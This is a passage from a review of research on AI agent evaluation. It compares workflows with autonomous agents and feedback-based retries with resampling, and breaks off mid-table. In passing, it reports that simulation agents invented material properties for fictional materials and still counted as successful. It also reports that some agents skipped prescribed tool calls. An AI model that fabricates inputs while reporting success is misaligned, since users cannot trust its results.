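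The researchers kept starting new episodes until each system had produced 100 working agents, so the final counts are equal by design. The number of episodes each system needed is more informative.

| System | Episodes | Successful at the end | Average repairs per success | Exact tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 117 | 85.5% | 0 | 57.7% |
| Cline | 117 | 85.5% | 1.89 | 48.6% |
| Roo | 137 | 73.0% | 2.08 | 38.1% |

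All of the specialist's successes came at the first attempt. Some of Cline's needed repairs, so its first-attempt rate must have been below its final 85.5%. Those repairs brought Cline, a general agent, level with the specialist. Roo, the other general agent, was still behind after its repairs.

The last column of the table shows how often agents called exactly the prescribed tools in the prescribed order, in a further test of the 300 working agents on 30,543 cases. The specialist's agents stayed ahead on this measure. The other agents mostly failed by skipping calls, because they tended to answer as soon as they had enough information. A bank that has to follow a set process would count this as a fault, but a user who only wants the answer might not.

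The conditions suited a workflow because the researchers designed both the specialist and the ten processes, and each process had a single correct path for any given input. A plan made in advance nearly always fits such tasks, so the general agents had little chance to benefit from their flexibility.

### Guidance for service agents and program proofs

Designers can also give an autonomous agent a workflow as advice. In *WISE-Flow*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used records of earlier runs to write workflows for customer-service agents. Each workflow lists the steps and what must be true before each one. They tested several forms of guidance on 76 simulated tasks, with ten runs per task. The table shows all successful runs and, separately, those that succeeded without any trial and error.

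| Guidance | Solved without errors | Solved overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 87.0% |
| Raw records of earlier runs | 71.6% | 88.9% |
| Workflow in plain text | 70.9% | 93.0% |
| Structured workflow | 85.0% | 93.5% |

The structured workflow led the unguided agent by 25 percentage points on error-free success but by only 6.5 points on overall success. Its lead over the plain-text workflow was 14 points on the first measure and half a point on the second. The structure mostly helped the agent avoid errors along the way, which matters to a customer who has to watch it make mistakes.

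These errors occurred at steps within a single episode, so the figures are not scores for successive graded attempts. The guidance also came from earlier runs on the same tasks, so it gave the agent about as much advance knowledge as a workflow can contain. Zhou and colleagues warn that their system could misjudge how far an agent has got in a procedure with many branches and then suggest the wrong next steps.

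Another kind of guidance helped agents prove that programs do what they should. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned experts' diagnoses of failed proofs into a kit of written procedures. They tested it on 31 small programs under three sets of language rules: ordinary ones, ones with unfamiliar symbols, and ones with swapped meanings, where a minus sign might mean addition. An agent had to state what each program does in a form that a proof checker would accept. Agents attempted each combination of program and rules four times without the kit and four times with it.

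| Language rules | Runs accepted, without and with kit | Programs solved at least once, without and with kit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86% and 90% | 31 and 31 of 31 |
| Unfamiliar symbols | 73% and 88% | 29 and 30 of 31 |
| Swapped meanings | 59% and 74% | 24 and 30 of 31 |
| All | 73% and 84% | 84 and 91 of 93 |

Every combination got all four runs even if an early one succeeded, so the last column is a pass@4 score, not a measure of recovery. Under ordinary rules, the kit's small advantage disappeared over four runs because the agent solved every program with or without it. Under swapped meanings, the advantage grew from 15 to 19 percentage points. The agent failed all four runs on seven programs without the kit and on one program with it. Advance knowledge can therefore still help over repeated tries when the agent is unlikely to discover the same thing by itself.

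The kit may not account for the whole improvement, since the agents without it had received a less complete list of the checker's rules. In a newer experiment under swapped meanings, every agent received the complete rules and had one run per program. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 19 of 31 programs passed with the kit and 15 without it. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 16 passed with the kit and 17 without it. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

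### One model in both kinds of system

*Kimi-Dev* offers a more direct comparison, because Yang and colleagues also adapted their model to work as an autonomous agent. After further training on about 5,000 recorded runs of SWE-agent, the model resolved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified in single runs, nearly the same as the 48.0% it had resolved with one patch in the Agentless pipeline. The full pipeline, with 40 patches and 40 tests, resolved 12 percentage points more.

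The agent did better than the pipeline when both were given many runs. It solved 74.0% of tasks at least once in ten runs, while the pipeline needed 30 runs to reach 73.8%. The agent's runs evidently covered a wider range of solutions. These are pass@k scores from independent runs, so they are not evidence that the agent learns from failure.

The agent's runs provide further evidence. The researchers used another language model to find the point at which the agent had completed its first fix but not yet tested it. Submitting then would have resolved 605 cases over three runs of the benchmark, or about 40%. By the end of the runs, the agent had resolved 718, or about 48%. The single-patch pipeline was therefore about eight points ahead of the agent's first fix and level with its final result. The comparison is rough because the agent had received extra training and the pipeline ran only once,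 but it matches the W and A example up to the point where the scores meet.

Training on the pipeline's fixed workflow also improved both the agent's first fixes and its later corrections. With only the SWE-agent training, the agent resolved 484 cases at the first fix and gained 94 more by the end. With the pipeline training added, it resolved 605 at the first fix and gained 113 more. Better first attempts therefore don't have to come at the expense of recovery.

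### Workflows that also finish ahead

In several comparisons, the workflow also has the higher final score. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) wrote fixed workflows for 19 tasks in areas such as finance, medicine and planning. They compared each with a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls in an order it chooses. Both used the same model and tools. The workflows averaged 0.64 and the agents 0.56, where the score was usually the share of correct answers.

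The workflows had their biggest leads on questions about financial reports (0.75 against 0.32) and tax rules (0.50 against 0.15). The agents were ahead on seven of the 19 tasks, including questions about dates (0.93 against 0.84) and retail customer service (0.56 against 0.52). Their tool calls often failed, and correcting themselves during a run was not enough for them to catch up on average.

The researchers tuned the workflows on practice data over about six weeks but gave the agents a default prompt. They also tested single model calls without tools, which averaged 0.56 with hand-tuned prompts, the same as the agents, and 0.50 when the prompts could not suggest a procedure. Some of the workflows' lead may therefore reflect knowledge that better instructions could have given the agents.

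A specialised procedure can have an even larger advantage in the field it was made for. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) presents a system that diagnoses and repairs faulty AI workflows. The system repaired 71.3% of them, while SWE-agent, which was designed for ordinary software, repaired 43.7%.

According to *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), Agentless resolved more issues in 2024 than the agentic systems used for comparison. Results that Yang and colleagues collected suggest that the two approaches still performed similarly with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resolved 50.8% of SWE-bench Verified in an Agentless-style pipeline with 40 patches and 49.0% in SWE-agent.

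### Agents that lead from the first submission

Newer models often do better in an autonomous loop from the first attempt. The harness comparison by Zhao and colleagues allowed one submission per task, so its first-attempt and final scores are the same. The table gives the number of tasks resolved out of 100.

| Harness | Control | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
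| OpenCode | Autonomous | 61 | 51 | 44 |
| OpenHands | Autonomous | 63 | 42 | 54 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Autonomous | 57 | 49 | 22 |
| SWE-agent | Autonomous | 22 | 51 | 31 |
| AutoCodeRover | Partly fixed | 19 | 28 | 27 |
| Agentless | Fixed | 39 | 23 | 17 |

With every model, the best autonomous harness resolved 24 to 37 more tasks than Agentless. Autonomous harnesses resolved more tasks than Agentless in 11 of the 12 pairings. The exception was SWE-agent with Qwen3-Coder-Next, the combination that often got stuck. With that model, the autonomous harnesses resolved between 22 and 63 tasks.

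These results understate what Agentless can do, because the researchers limited it to one patch and switched off its internal tests, which can give a workflow an early lead. Inadequate validation accounted for 41% of Agentless's failures with Devstral-Small. In *Kimi-Dev*, writing and testing many patches added 12 percentage points. A gain of that size would narrow the gaps in the table, but it would not close any gap between Agentless and the best autonomous harness.

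Coding agents also did well in *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026), which compares them with fixed workflows for inventing and improving algorithms, though neither approach was consistently ahead. On a scheduling problem, four coding agents had average gaps of 0.45% to 1.08% (lower is better), compared with 1.94% for a fixed workflow called ReEvo. Another workflow, OpenEvolve, had an advantage on the same problem, but a coding agent did better at improving a more complex, existing program.

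### The search for an actual reversal

No published study appears to show the full reversal, in which a workflow-guided tool leads on first attempts and an autonomous agent leads after retries on the same tasks. The case for it rests on the mechanisms above and partial evidence. Early leads shrank or vanished in the comparison with Cline, in *WISE-Flow*, and within the runs of *Kimi-Dev*, but the autonomous side did not end up ahead in any of them.

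Some published rankings reverse, but for other reasons or by tiny margins. In *WISE-Flow*, agents with the plain-text workflow had slightly fewer error-free successes than agents with raw records, but more successes overall. The early difference was about six of 760 runs. The two small models that swapped places in the experiments by Liufu and colleagues were also nearly tied, and both ran under the same procedure.

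*Agentic Fuzzing* (2026), a study of agents that hunt for software bugs, shows a clearer reversal. When each design could investigate 100 starting points, a pipeline with four fixed stages found the most bugs, nine. When each design could spend 1,000 dollars, a single agent that organised its own work found eight bugs and the pipeline found three. The agent was cheaper to run and investigated 82 starting points, compared with 39 for the pipeline. Each design ran only once per setting, and the ranking changed with the type of limit, not with the number of attempts.

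A direct test would run the same model in a workflow and in an autonomous harness, give both the same error messages after each failed submission, and record the score after every attempt. Researchers could combine the designs of *Pairing Matters*, which includes both kinds of harness, and *FC-SWE*, by Liufu and colleagues, which includes repeated submissions.

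## Whether recovery is more than trying again

A final score can rise with every extra attempt even if the agent ignores its earlier failures, because each attempt is another chance to get the task right. The score therefore measures recovery only if some later successes come from using information from those failures.

Researchers can test whether recovery is more than trying again by comparing retries that see the failure with new attempts that don't, using the same first failures and the same number of attempts. The difference in success rate is how much seeing the failure helps.

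Comparing retries with a single attempt can greatly overstate the benefit of feedback. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small models short Python exercises and allowed up to eight retries. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of the exercises on its first attempt. Retries that included its failed program and the test output raised the score by 12.2 percentage points to 68.8%, but resampling without that feedback raised it to 74.9%.

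Which approach works better probably depends on the kind of mistake. A fresh run will often avoid a random slip, but will probably repeat a habitual mistake, such as calling a function that the installed version of a library no longer has.

### Training a model to use its failures

Liufu and colleagues made this comparison on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three versions of Qwen3.5-4B: the original, one trained with standard reinforcement learning, and one trained to recover from failed patches. All three ran in the SWE-agent harness under the same limits. Before each retry, the researchers restored the project and gave the model the failed patch and an excerpt from the output of the official tests.

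Both kinds of training used 4,518 tasks from projects that do not appear in SWE-bench Verified. In the standard method, the model makes eight independent attempts at a task, and training reinforces those that did better than the others. The recovery method adds a second attempt after each failure. Every attempt i receives a reward r of 1 if its own patch passes and 0 if it fails. The strength of the reinforcement depends on

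A_i = (r_i − b_i) / s_i

where b_i is the average reward of the other attempts at the same task and s_i is the standard deviation of those rewards.

Suppose two of the eight first attempts succeed, and so does one of the six retries. For the successful retry, the other 13 attempts have an average reward of 2/13, so A is positive and training makes similar behaviour more likely. For a failed attempt, the other 13 average 3/13, so A is negative. A failed first patch gets no credit for a later success, so training does not encourage careless first patches.

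The table shows the results over three repetitions. The last two columns give conditional recovery after two attempts.

| Version of the model | Resolved@1 | Resolved@2 with feedback | Recovery with feedback | Recovery by resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| Standard training | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| Recovery training | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% | 17.0% |

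The original model and the one with standard training did better when they started fresh than when they retried with feedback. Only the model with recovery training did better with feedback. If all three had started fresh on the second attempt, their scores after two attempts would have been about 37.8%, 50.2% and 51.6%. Recovery training would have led standard training by 1.4 points instead of 4.3, so most of its lead depended on using feedback.

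However, the differences between feedback and resampling are small, at 17 to 27 episodes out of roughly 900 to 1,100 failures per model. Even if every episode is treated as independent, each difference is less than two standard errors, so chance could explain any one of them. The contrast between the two trained models is slightly better supported, at about two standard errors.

### Which part of the feedback helped

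Liufu and colleagues also varied what the model with recovery training saw before its second attempt.

| Information about the failure | Conditional recovery |
|---|---|
| None | 17.0% |
| Failed patch only | 15.7% |
| Failed patch and test output | 19.0% |
| Test output only | 20.4% |

The test output appears to have helped, while the failed patch may have made things worse. Again, the differences are small, and the researchers do not claim that leaving out the patch is better.

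The researchers also trained a version that made second attempts after failures but never saw what had gone wrong. When they tested it with feedback, it recovered 12.6% of its failures, against 19.0% for the version that had seen patches and test output in training. Practice at second attempts was therefore not enough to teach the model to use feedback.

Training can also affect first attempts and recovery differently. In one repetition, further training raised Resolved@1 from 43.2% to 43.8% but reduced conditional recovery from 20.4% to 15.7%. The drop in recovery outweighed the first-attempt gain, so Resolved@2 fell from 54.8% to 52.6%.

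One task shows what a model can learn from test output. The Python library Astropy automatically converts certain arrays when a user adds them to a table, and the issue discusses warning users before changing this behaviour. Both trained models first submitted patches that issued a warning and failed the two target tests. The model with standard training then submitted the same patch again, while the model with recovery training removed the warning and passed.

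The model did use feedback here, but that feedback showed what the tests accepted, which may differ from what the issue required. Liufu and colleagues note that passing the tests does not show full compliance with the proposed change. Whether a user could supply such feedback is a separate question.

The experiment has other limits. The researchers chose which stage of the recovery training to evaluate partly by its performance on 100 of the 500 test tasks, which may have inflated the result. They trained each main version only once. Recovery training also used more computation because it included the second attempts.

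### Up to eleven attempts

All three models continued to improve with more attempts. The table also shows the average number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task, in millions.

| Version of the model | Resolved@11 | Tokens, 1 attempt | Tokens, 2 attempts | Tokens, 11 attempts | Tokens to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1% | 2.36 | 4.06 | 14.51 | 13.57 |
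| Standard training | 67.3% | 1.96 | 3.29 | 10.96 | 6.29 |
| Recovery training | 70.7% | 1.89 | 3.15 | 10.17 | 5.08 |

The token counts are estimates and include the failed attempts. The original model needed ten attempts to reach 60%, the model with standard training needed five, and the model with recovery training needed four.

Later attempts solved far fewer additional tasks per token than early ones. For the model with recovery training, the first attempt used 1.89 million tokens per task and solved 41.7% of tasks. The second added 1.26 million tokens and 11.1 percentage points. The remaining nine together added 7.02 million tokens and 17.9 points.

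More attempts also narrowed the gap in recovery rates. After two attempts, the original model had solved 11.6% of the tasks it first failed, and the model with recovery training had solved 19.0%. After eleven attempts, the rates were 46.0% and 49.8%. A model with little ability to use feedback can therefore still recover many tasks if it gets enough attempts. The narrower gap doesn't mean the original model had become almost as good at recovering, because its failures included more easy tasks.

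Liufu and colleagues report the comparison with resampling only for two attempts, so we cannot tell how much of the 70.7% came from feedback and how much fresh runs would also have achieved.

### Repair and resampling on short programs

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had raised the same doubt about older models in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama on self-contained Python problems. Each model wrote one or more programs, ran the tests, explained each failure and wrote repairs. The researchers counted every program and compared the results with those from the same number of independent samples.

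Repair helped only in some settings. On a set of harder problems, GPT-4 did best when it wrote many initial programs rather than repairing a few of them many times. Ten initial programs with one repair each gave a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 independent samples. Two initial programs with ten repairs each gave 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 independent samples. A varied set of initial programs was more likely to contain one that was close to correct.

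Olausson and colleagues asked 16 programmers to explain the faults in 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong. GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% of the time with the programmers' explanations. GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. Seeing a failure can therefore be very useful if someone diagnoses it correctly, although the programmers could also contribute ideas for a solution that GPT-4 lacked.

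Verma found that small models often stuck with their first idea. When they saw their failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Showing the real test output along with the failed program made no measurable difference compared with only saying that the program was wrong, which suggests that the models got little from the output.

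Across six model configurations, the harm shrank as first attempts improved. Seeing a failed program with the bare notice lowered performance by 13.8 points for a model that initially solved 20.1% of the exercises, but by only 1.9 points for one that initially solved 70.9%. Editing a failed program is reasonable if it is nearly correct, but wastes the attempt if it is hopeless.

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about repair. All seven models improved over five attempts, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. These gains are measured against a single attempt, so they include the benefit of simply trying again. The largest gain, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also partly technical, because the model's reasoning text sometimes kept the harness from extracting its code.

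For four of the models, repair was also compared with five independent samples. Resampling did better for Llama 3.1 8B, at 79.9% against 76.8%. Repair did better for Llama 3.3 70B, at 93.3% against 90.9%, a difference of four problems, and for Llama 4 Scout, at 89.6% against 86.0%. Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% either way.

During repair, the model also chose its most likely continuation every time, but it sampled more randomly for the independent programs. Arimbur acknowledges that this difference makes it impossible to isolate the effect of feedback.

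The study also reports that repair used fewer tokens than resampling, with 112,000 against 231,000 for the 70B model. Much of this advantage comes from repair stopping at the first success. It generated 236 programs in total, while resampling generated five for each of the 164 problems, or 820. In Verma's experiments, where both conditions stopped at the first success, resampling used the fewest tokens.

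### Recovery where a fresh run might also succeed

*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) tracked how GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired their own programs. Each model wrote five programs per task and could then repair each failed one over several rounds. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the other four had already passed. Recovery correlated more strongly with whether any of the first five programs had passed (0.71) than with how many tests the failed program had passed (0.31).

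Recovery was therefore concentrated on tasks that the model could already solve some of the time. Resampling alone would produce the same pattern, since a new attempt is most likely to succeed on these tasks. But feedback could also help most where the model has the necessary knowledge and has only made a mistake. Resampling is a plausible explanation, but the pattern doesn't prove that the feedback had no effect.

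Even these stronger models could get stuck. When they saw only a critique of the latest failure, about 38% of the programs that never recovered stayed unchanged for ten attempts. The share was about 49% when they saw the full history of earlier repairs. The full history did not improve recovery overall, and it reduced the recovery rate on the hardest problems by 7.5 points.

### Why the results differ

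The table lists the direct comparisons. Each figure is the share of all tasks solved by the end, and the resampling figures for Liufu and colleagues are calculated from their recovery rates.

| Study and model | Tasks | Attempts allowed | With feedback | By resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | Short programs | 9 | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| Verma, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Short programs | 9 | 81.0% | 82.0% |
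| Arimbur, Llama 3.1 8B | Short programs | 5 | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Arimbur, Llama 3.3 70B | Short programs | 5 | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Liufu and colleagues, original 4B | Software projects | 2 | 36.3% | 37.8% |
| Liufu and colleagues, standard training | Software projects | 2 | 48.5% | 50.2% |
| Liufu and colleagues, recovery training | Software projects | 2 | 52.8% | 51.6% |

Model strength accounts for part of the pattern. Weak models tend to do better starting fresh than working from feedback, but this gap shrinks or reverses in stronger models. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* similarly found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 improved steadily over several rounds, while other models stopped improving early.

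Whether feedback works better than resampling seems to depend on what a model has practised as well as how strong it is. Standard training raised Qwen3.5-4B's first-attempt score by 11 points, but feedback remained worse than resampling. Recovery training added only about three more points to that score, yet feedback then did better than resampling.

How much an error message helps also depends on the type of fault. In the HumanEval runs, Arimbur found that models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name but only about 45% of those in which the program ran and gave a wrong answer. The message for an undefined name identifies the missing name, whereas the message for a wrong answer often shows only that the answer is wrong, so the model has to find the reason itself. A comparison on tasks that produce many undefined-name errors could favour feedback, while one on difficult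 algorithms might not.

Retry budgets also differ between short exercises and software projects. A retry on a short exercise takes a few lines of code, and eight retries give an agent many chances to succeed by luck. A retry on a software project may take dozens of steps. If an agent could keep what it had learned about the project, feedback might save much of that work. Liufu and colleagues reset the project before each retry, so their result may understate the benefit of feedback for agents that continue in the same session.

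These comparisons also tested models well behind today's best, the strongest being GPT-4 and open models such as Llama 3.3 70B. The trend suggests that current agents should make better use of feedback, but not how much better.

### Advice that works for any failure

Retries with feedback can beat resampling even if the agent makes no use of its particular failure. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) showed this with programs that control a simulated robot arm. After a failure, fixed rules identified the type of fault and added a short instruction to the prompt, such as to lift the object after grasping it. The scene then reset, and the model wrote a new program.

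Over five retries, the model recovered 85.3% of 252 failures with these instructions and 68.3% by resampling. It recovered 86.1% when the researchers gave it instructions from other failures on the same task, choosing a different type of fault where possible. It also recovered 86.1% with a single fixed instruction for each task. The instructions evidently helped because they contained good advice about the task, and matching them to the failure brought no detectable benefit. Given the uncertainty in these results, matching could still raise or lower recovery by several percentage points.

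In a separate test on 700 scenes, a prompt that included the fixed instruction from the start raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts, success reached 92.4%, compared with 89.6% for the model that received instructions only after failing. The prompt also changed the wording of the request, so the instruction may not account for the whole improvement.

Wrong advice reduced recovery. On a task in which the robot had to grasp a nut by its rim, the model's instructions were to grasp the object's centre. The model recovered from 82.5% of failures with these instructions and 97.5% by resampling.

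Liufu and colleagues tried a similar check by giving their model test output from a different failed attempt at the same task. The result was inconclusive, partly because different patches can fail the same tests, so both outputs may contain the same clue about what the task requires. Showing that an agent uses its own failure therefore requires feedback from that failure to work better than both resampling and equally useful advice that isn't based on the failure.

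Some failures contain information that is useful beyond the solution that failed. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that build machine-learning models by exploring many versions of a program. AIDE, one of these agents, had access to the error message from a crash only when writing the next version. Other branches often repeated the mistake, and 46.0% of all versions hit a bug that had already occurred in the same run.

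The researchers added a shared list of failed methods and working alternatives. For example, if one branch failed because a library no longer accepted a setting, every later version received the replacement. The share of repeated bugs fell to 7.8%. The first repair fixed 72.4% of bugs, up from 41.4%, and the average number of repairs fell from 6.43 to 1.40. All runs used GPT-5-mini, so a stronger model cannot explain the change.

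These were habitual mistakes, which starting over does little to fix. The shared list also reduced the median number of steps before the first valid solution from six to zero, because agents could avoid the bugs from the start. Recovery can thus lead to better first attempts. However, the new system also stopped unpromising branches after a timeout, so the list may not account for all of the improvement.

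### Successful runs that contained errors

In many successful runs, the agent recovers from an error before it submits anything. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao and colleagues also compared the 1,184 failed command-line runs with 610 successful ones, using notes on each run that language models drafted and people checked and completed. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. A score that penalised every error would therefore have marked down most of the successful runs.

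The agent also responded more consistently to signs of trouble in successful runs. These signs appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. When they appeared, the agent responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed runs did it do so before recovery became impossible. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, and failed ones took 12.

The runs do not show that responding to errors caused the success. Easy tasks may produce clear messages with obvious fixes, so that agents both respond more often and succeed more often. The researchers describe their comparisons as observational. They also cite an earlier analysis of 9,374 runs in which longer runs seemed more likely to fail, but the relationship reversed when the analysts accounted for task difficulty.

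How the researchers counted responses probably also widens the gap. They identified the point of no return in hindsight, as the step after which a failed run never got back on course. The median was around step 12, but the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. In many failed runs, the agent may therefore have had nothing to respond to before the point of no return. A successful run has no such point, so its agent had the whole run to respond.

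Researchers could test whether seeing an error message causes agents to succeed more often by copying a run at the moment the message appears, then continuing some copies with the message and others without it. The task and all earlier work would be the same, so a higher success rate among the copies with the message would be due to the message.

### Office tasks and the effect of tools

Comparing agents with single answers can also exaggerate recovery. In *Mind the Gap*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 200 Word, Excel and PowerPoint tasks from a Chinese computer-skills examination. Each task is worth up to 100 points, with partial credit for details such as the right font or chart. They compared a model that wrote a program in a single response with a coding agent that used the same model and could run and correct its programs for up to an hour.

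| Model and condition | Average score | Programs that ran | PowerPoint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, single response | 36.2% | 56.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 68.8% | 99.0% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single response | 36.6% | 61.5% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 53.0% | 98.0% | 50.7% |

The agents clearly did better, but feedback wasn't their only advantage. They could also take many more steps and control Office directly through its programming interface, while the single responses were limited to a few Python libraries. This mattered especially in PowerPoint, where the Python library lacks many of the animation settings the tasks require. The inputs also differed, since the single-response condition included prepared instructions and screenshots, while the agents received the original examination files.

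Lv and colleagues warn that their results do not prove that repeated debugging caused the improvement. A large part of it came from getting programs to run at all, which may not have required much understanding of the errors. When GPT-5.5 had only a single response, 43.2% of its programs crashed. Generating new programs until one ran might have recovered some of that loss.

The extra work also did not always help. Codex scored below the single response from the same model on 23 of the 200 tasks, sometimes because later changes damaged a document that was already correct. To measure how much the agents gained from their failures, researchers would have to give both conditions the same tools and time but withhold the error messages from one.

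## The argument that the final result reflects real use

A user who receives a working program may not care whether the agent recovered by skill or by luck. This is the main reason for preferring final scores. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Users receive the end state of the agent's work, not its early tries.
2. Failed tries inside an episode do no harm.
3. In use, the agent gets feedback as good as in the test.
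4. In use, the agent has a similar budget.
5. The final check measures what users want.

If all five premises hold, the final resolution rate predicts an agent's usefulness better than its early-attempt pass rate does. The first two premises concern how a failed attempt affects the user. The other three concern how closely the test resembles real work, and they can be false even when the first two are true.

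### Who defends the argument and who rejects it

Authors usually defend only parts of this argument. In its guide to evaluations, Anthropic writes that it is "often better to grade what the agent produced, not the path it took", because agents regularly find valid approaches that test designers did not foresee. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks. Both companies argue against tests that require a fixed sequence of tool calls. Their advice does not settle whether to grade the first submission or the last, since the agent produced both.

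*Failure as a Process* (Zhao et al.) argues that evaluations should measure how well agents recover, not only whether they make errors. It also warns against relying solely on final outcomes, because a final score doesn't show when or why a run went wrong.

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) develops that objection by comparing two runs that solved the same SWE-bench task. Claude Code reached a targeted fix without any failed actions, while OpenCode, running a different model, took a longer path and succeeded only after repeated failed actions. The paper accepts counting both runs simply as successes when ranking systems or deciding on releases, but argues that people who build agents also need to see how the runs differed.

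Mehta rejects the argument most directly, saying that totals taken after repairs mostly show what a model can eventually achieve, whereas teams choosing a model usually need to know about "the unaided first attempt". This view seems to be supported by Anthropic's guide, which states that success on the first try is often what matters most in coding.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. A "try" in Anthropic's guide is a complete run, and the agents in Mehta's experiment built and tested a web application before a person graded it. Mehta's "first attempt" is therefore the result of a complete run without human help, and the objection is to scores taken after a person has stepped in. Whether premise 1 holds depends on whether the agent or a person has to notice the fault.

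### When the agent retries alone

If the agent finds and corrects its own mistake before handing over the work, the user receives only the corrected version. Scoring the first draft would then penalise the agent for a mistake the user never sees.

*PDE-Agents* (Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen, 2026) describes a system of this kind, which turns a plain-language request into a computer simulation of heat flow. When a simulation fails, the agent can change the settings and run it again without asking the user. The paper reports success rates of 85.4% on the first try and 97.8% overall, and concludes that self-correction is essential.

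The first figure is a share of the tasks given to the agents. The second is a share of simulation runs (1,339 of 1,369), and 805 of those runs came from a script that varied the settings automatically. The agents succeeded on the first try in 85.4% of tasks and after retries in another 10.3%, for a total of 95.7%. In the remaining 4.3%, the agent failed once and did not retry, so every task that the agents retried ended in success. Retries therefore added about 10 percentage points, not 12.

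"Success" here means that the simulation ran, whether or not its result was correct. In a separate test, the researchers removed the system's database of material properties and gave it ten tasks about fictional materials. The agents completed all ten by inventing the properties. In one case, the invented values produced a peak temperature of 2,949 kelvins instead of 2,000. The production record supports premise 1, because users had no part in the retries, but it doesn't establish whether premise 5 is true.

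### When a person has to report the fault

Mehta's experiment shows how much work a final score can leave out. The evaluator checked 14 functions of each application and gave 3 points for one that worked at once, 2 for one that worked after a single corrective prompt, and 1 for one that never worked. Each corrective prompt described the symptom but not how to fix it. The table compares 18 runs of Claude Opus 4.7 at each of two reasoning-effort settings. The figures in the fourth column are derived from the scores.

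| Reasoning effort | Perfect at first handover | Corrective prompts | Everything working at the end | Average score out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 runs (28%) | 16 | 17 runs (94%) | 41.0 |
| Extra high | 16 runs (89%) | 3 | 18 runs (100%) | 41.8 |

The two settings have almost equal final results, but the higher setting cut the tester's corrective prompts to about a fifth and raised the typical cost of a run by 9% to 29%.

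The effect may not carry over to other work. Mehta used one application and one evaluator, and the gain disappeared when the instructions also included a paragraph asking for a polished design. Even at the higher setting, only one of six runs with that paragraph was perfect at first.

The number of prompts also understates the work, because someone has to find each fault before reporting it. The evaluator built the application in a container and restarted it to check that its data survived. An ordinary user might discover such a fault only after losing data.

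Calboreanu (2026), in *Context Engineering*, found a large gap between first and final success in everyday work with AI tools. The study covers 200 of the author's own interactions over four months, mostly with Claude and ChatGPT, on tasks such as research papers, proposals, graphic design and code. Calboreanu prepared background documents and instructions for these interactions in advance, and compared them with another 50 that had no such preparation.

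| Interactions | Accepted at first | Accepted in the end | Average number of cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared, all 200 | 55.0% | 91.5% | 2.0 |
| Prepared, Claude (102) | 57.8% | 92.2% | 1.8 |
| Prepared, ChatGPT (98) | 52.0% | 90.8% | 2.2 |
| Unprepared (50) | 32.0% | 62.0% | 3.8 |

Calboreanu accepted 110 of the 200 prepared results at once and another 73 after revision, a recovery rate of 81% among the 90 that were not acceptable at first. This rate differs from an agent's conditional recovery on coding benchmarks because a person read each result, decided what was wrong and asked for a new version.

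Many of the early failures may not have been the tool's fault. Calboreanu links 72% of the revision cycles to incomplete context, such as a missing format requirement. If the second request supplies that requirement, the eventual success is partly due to the better request.

One person devised the method, did the work, judged the results and later reconstructed the unprepared comparison. The study shows how much first-attempt and final success can differ in one person's work, but it cannot give a general rate for either.

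GitHub records show a similar gap for code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code. Projects merged 475 of them (83.8%), but only 261 (46%) as first submitted. The other 214 merged pull requests were revised at least once.

People often do part of that revision themselves. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) reports that developers had added commits (saved sets of changes) to 4,339 of 6,819 accepted pull requests from coding agents, or 64%. Some of those commits may have extended the work instead of repairing it. Even so, people often wrote part of the merged code, so using the merge rate as the agent's final score gives the agent credit for their work.

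Some projects check less carefully. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study in which most AI-generated pull requests received no human review. In those cases, the project accepts or rejects the agent's own end state, as premise 1 assumes, but nobody has looked for faults that the automatic tests miss.

### What a report has to cost before the ranking changes

The early score is not necessarily the better guide when retries need human help. In the earlier example, tool W leads on the first attempt, and tool A recovers from more of its failures. Suppose both can make up to three attempts at each of 100 tasks, and a person has to find and report the fault before every retry.

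| | Tool W | Tool A |
|---|---|---|
| Reports before the second attempt | 50 | 65 |
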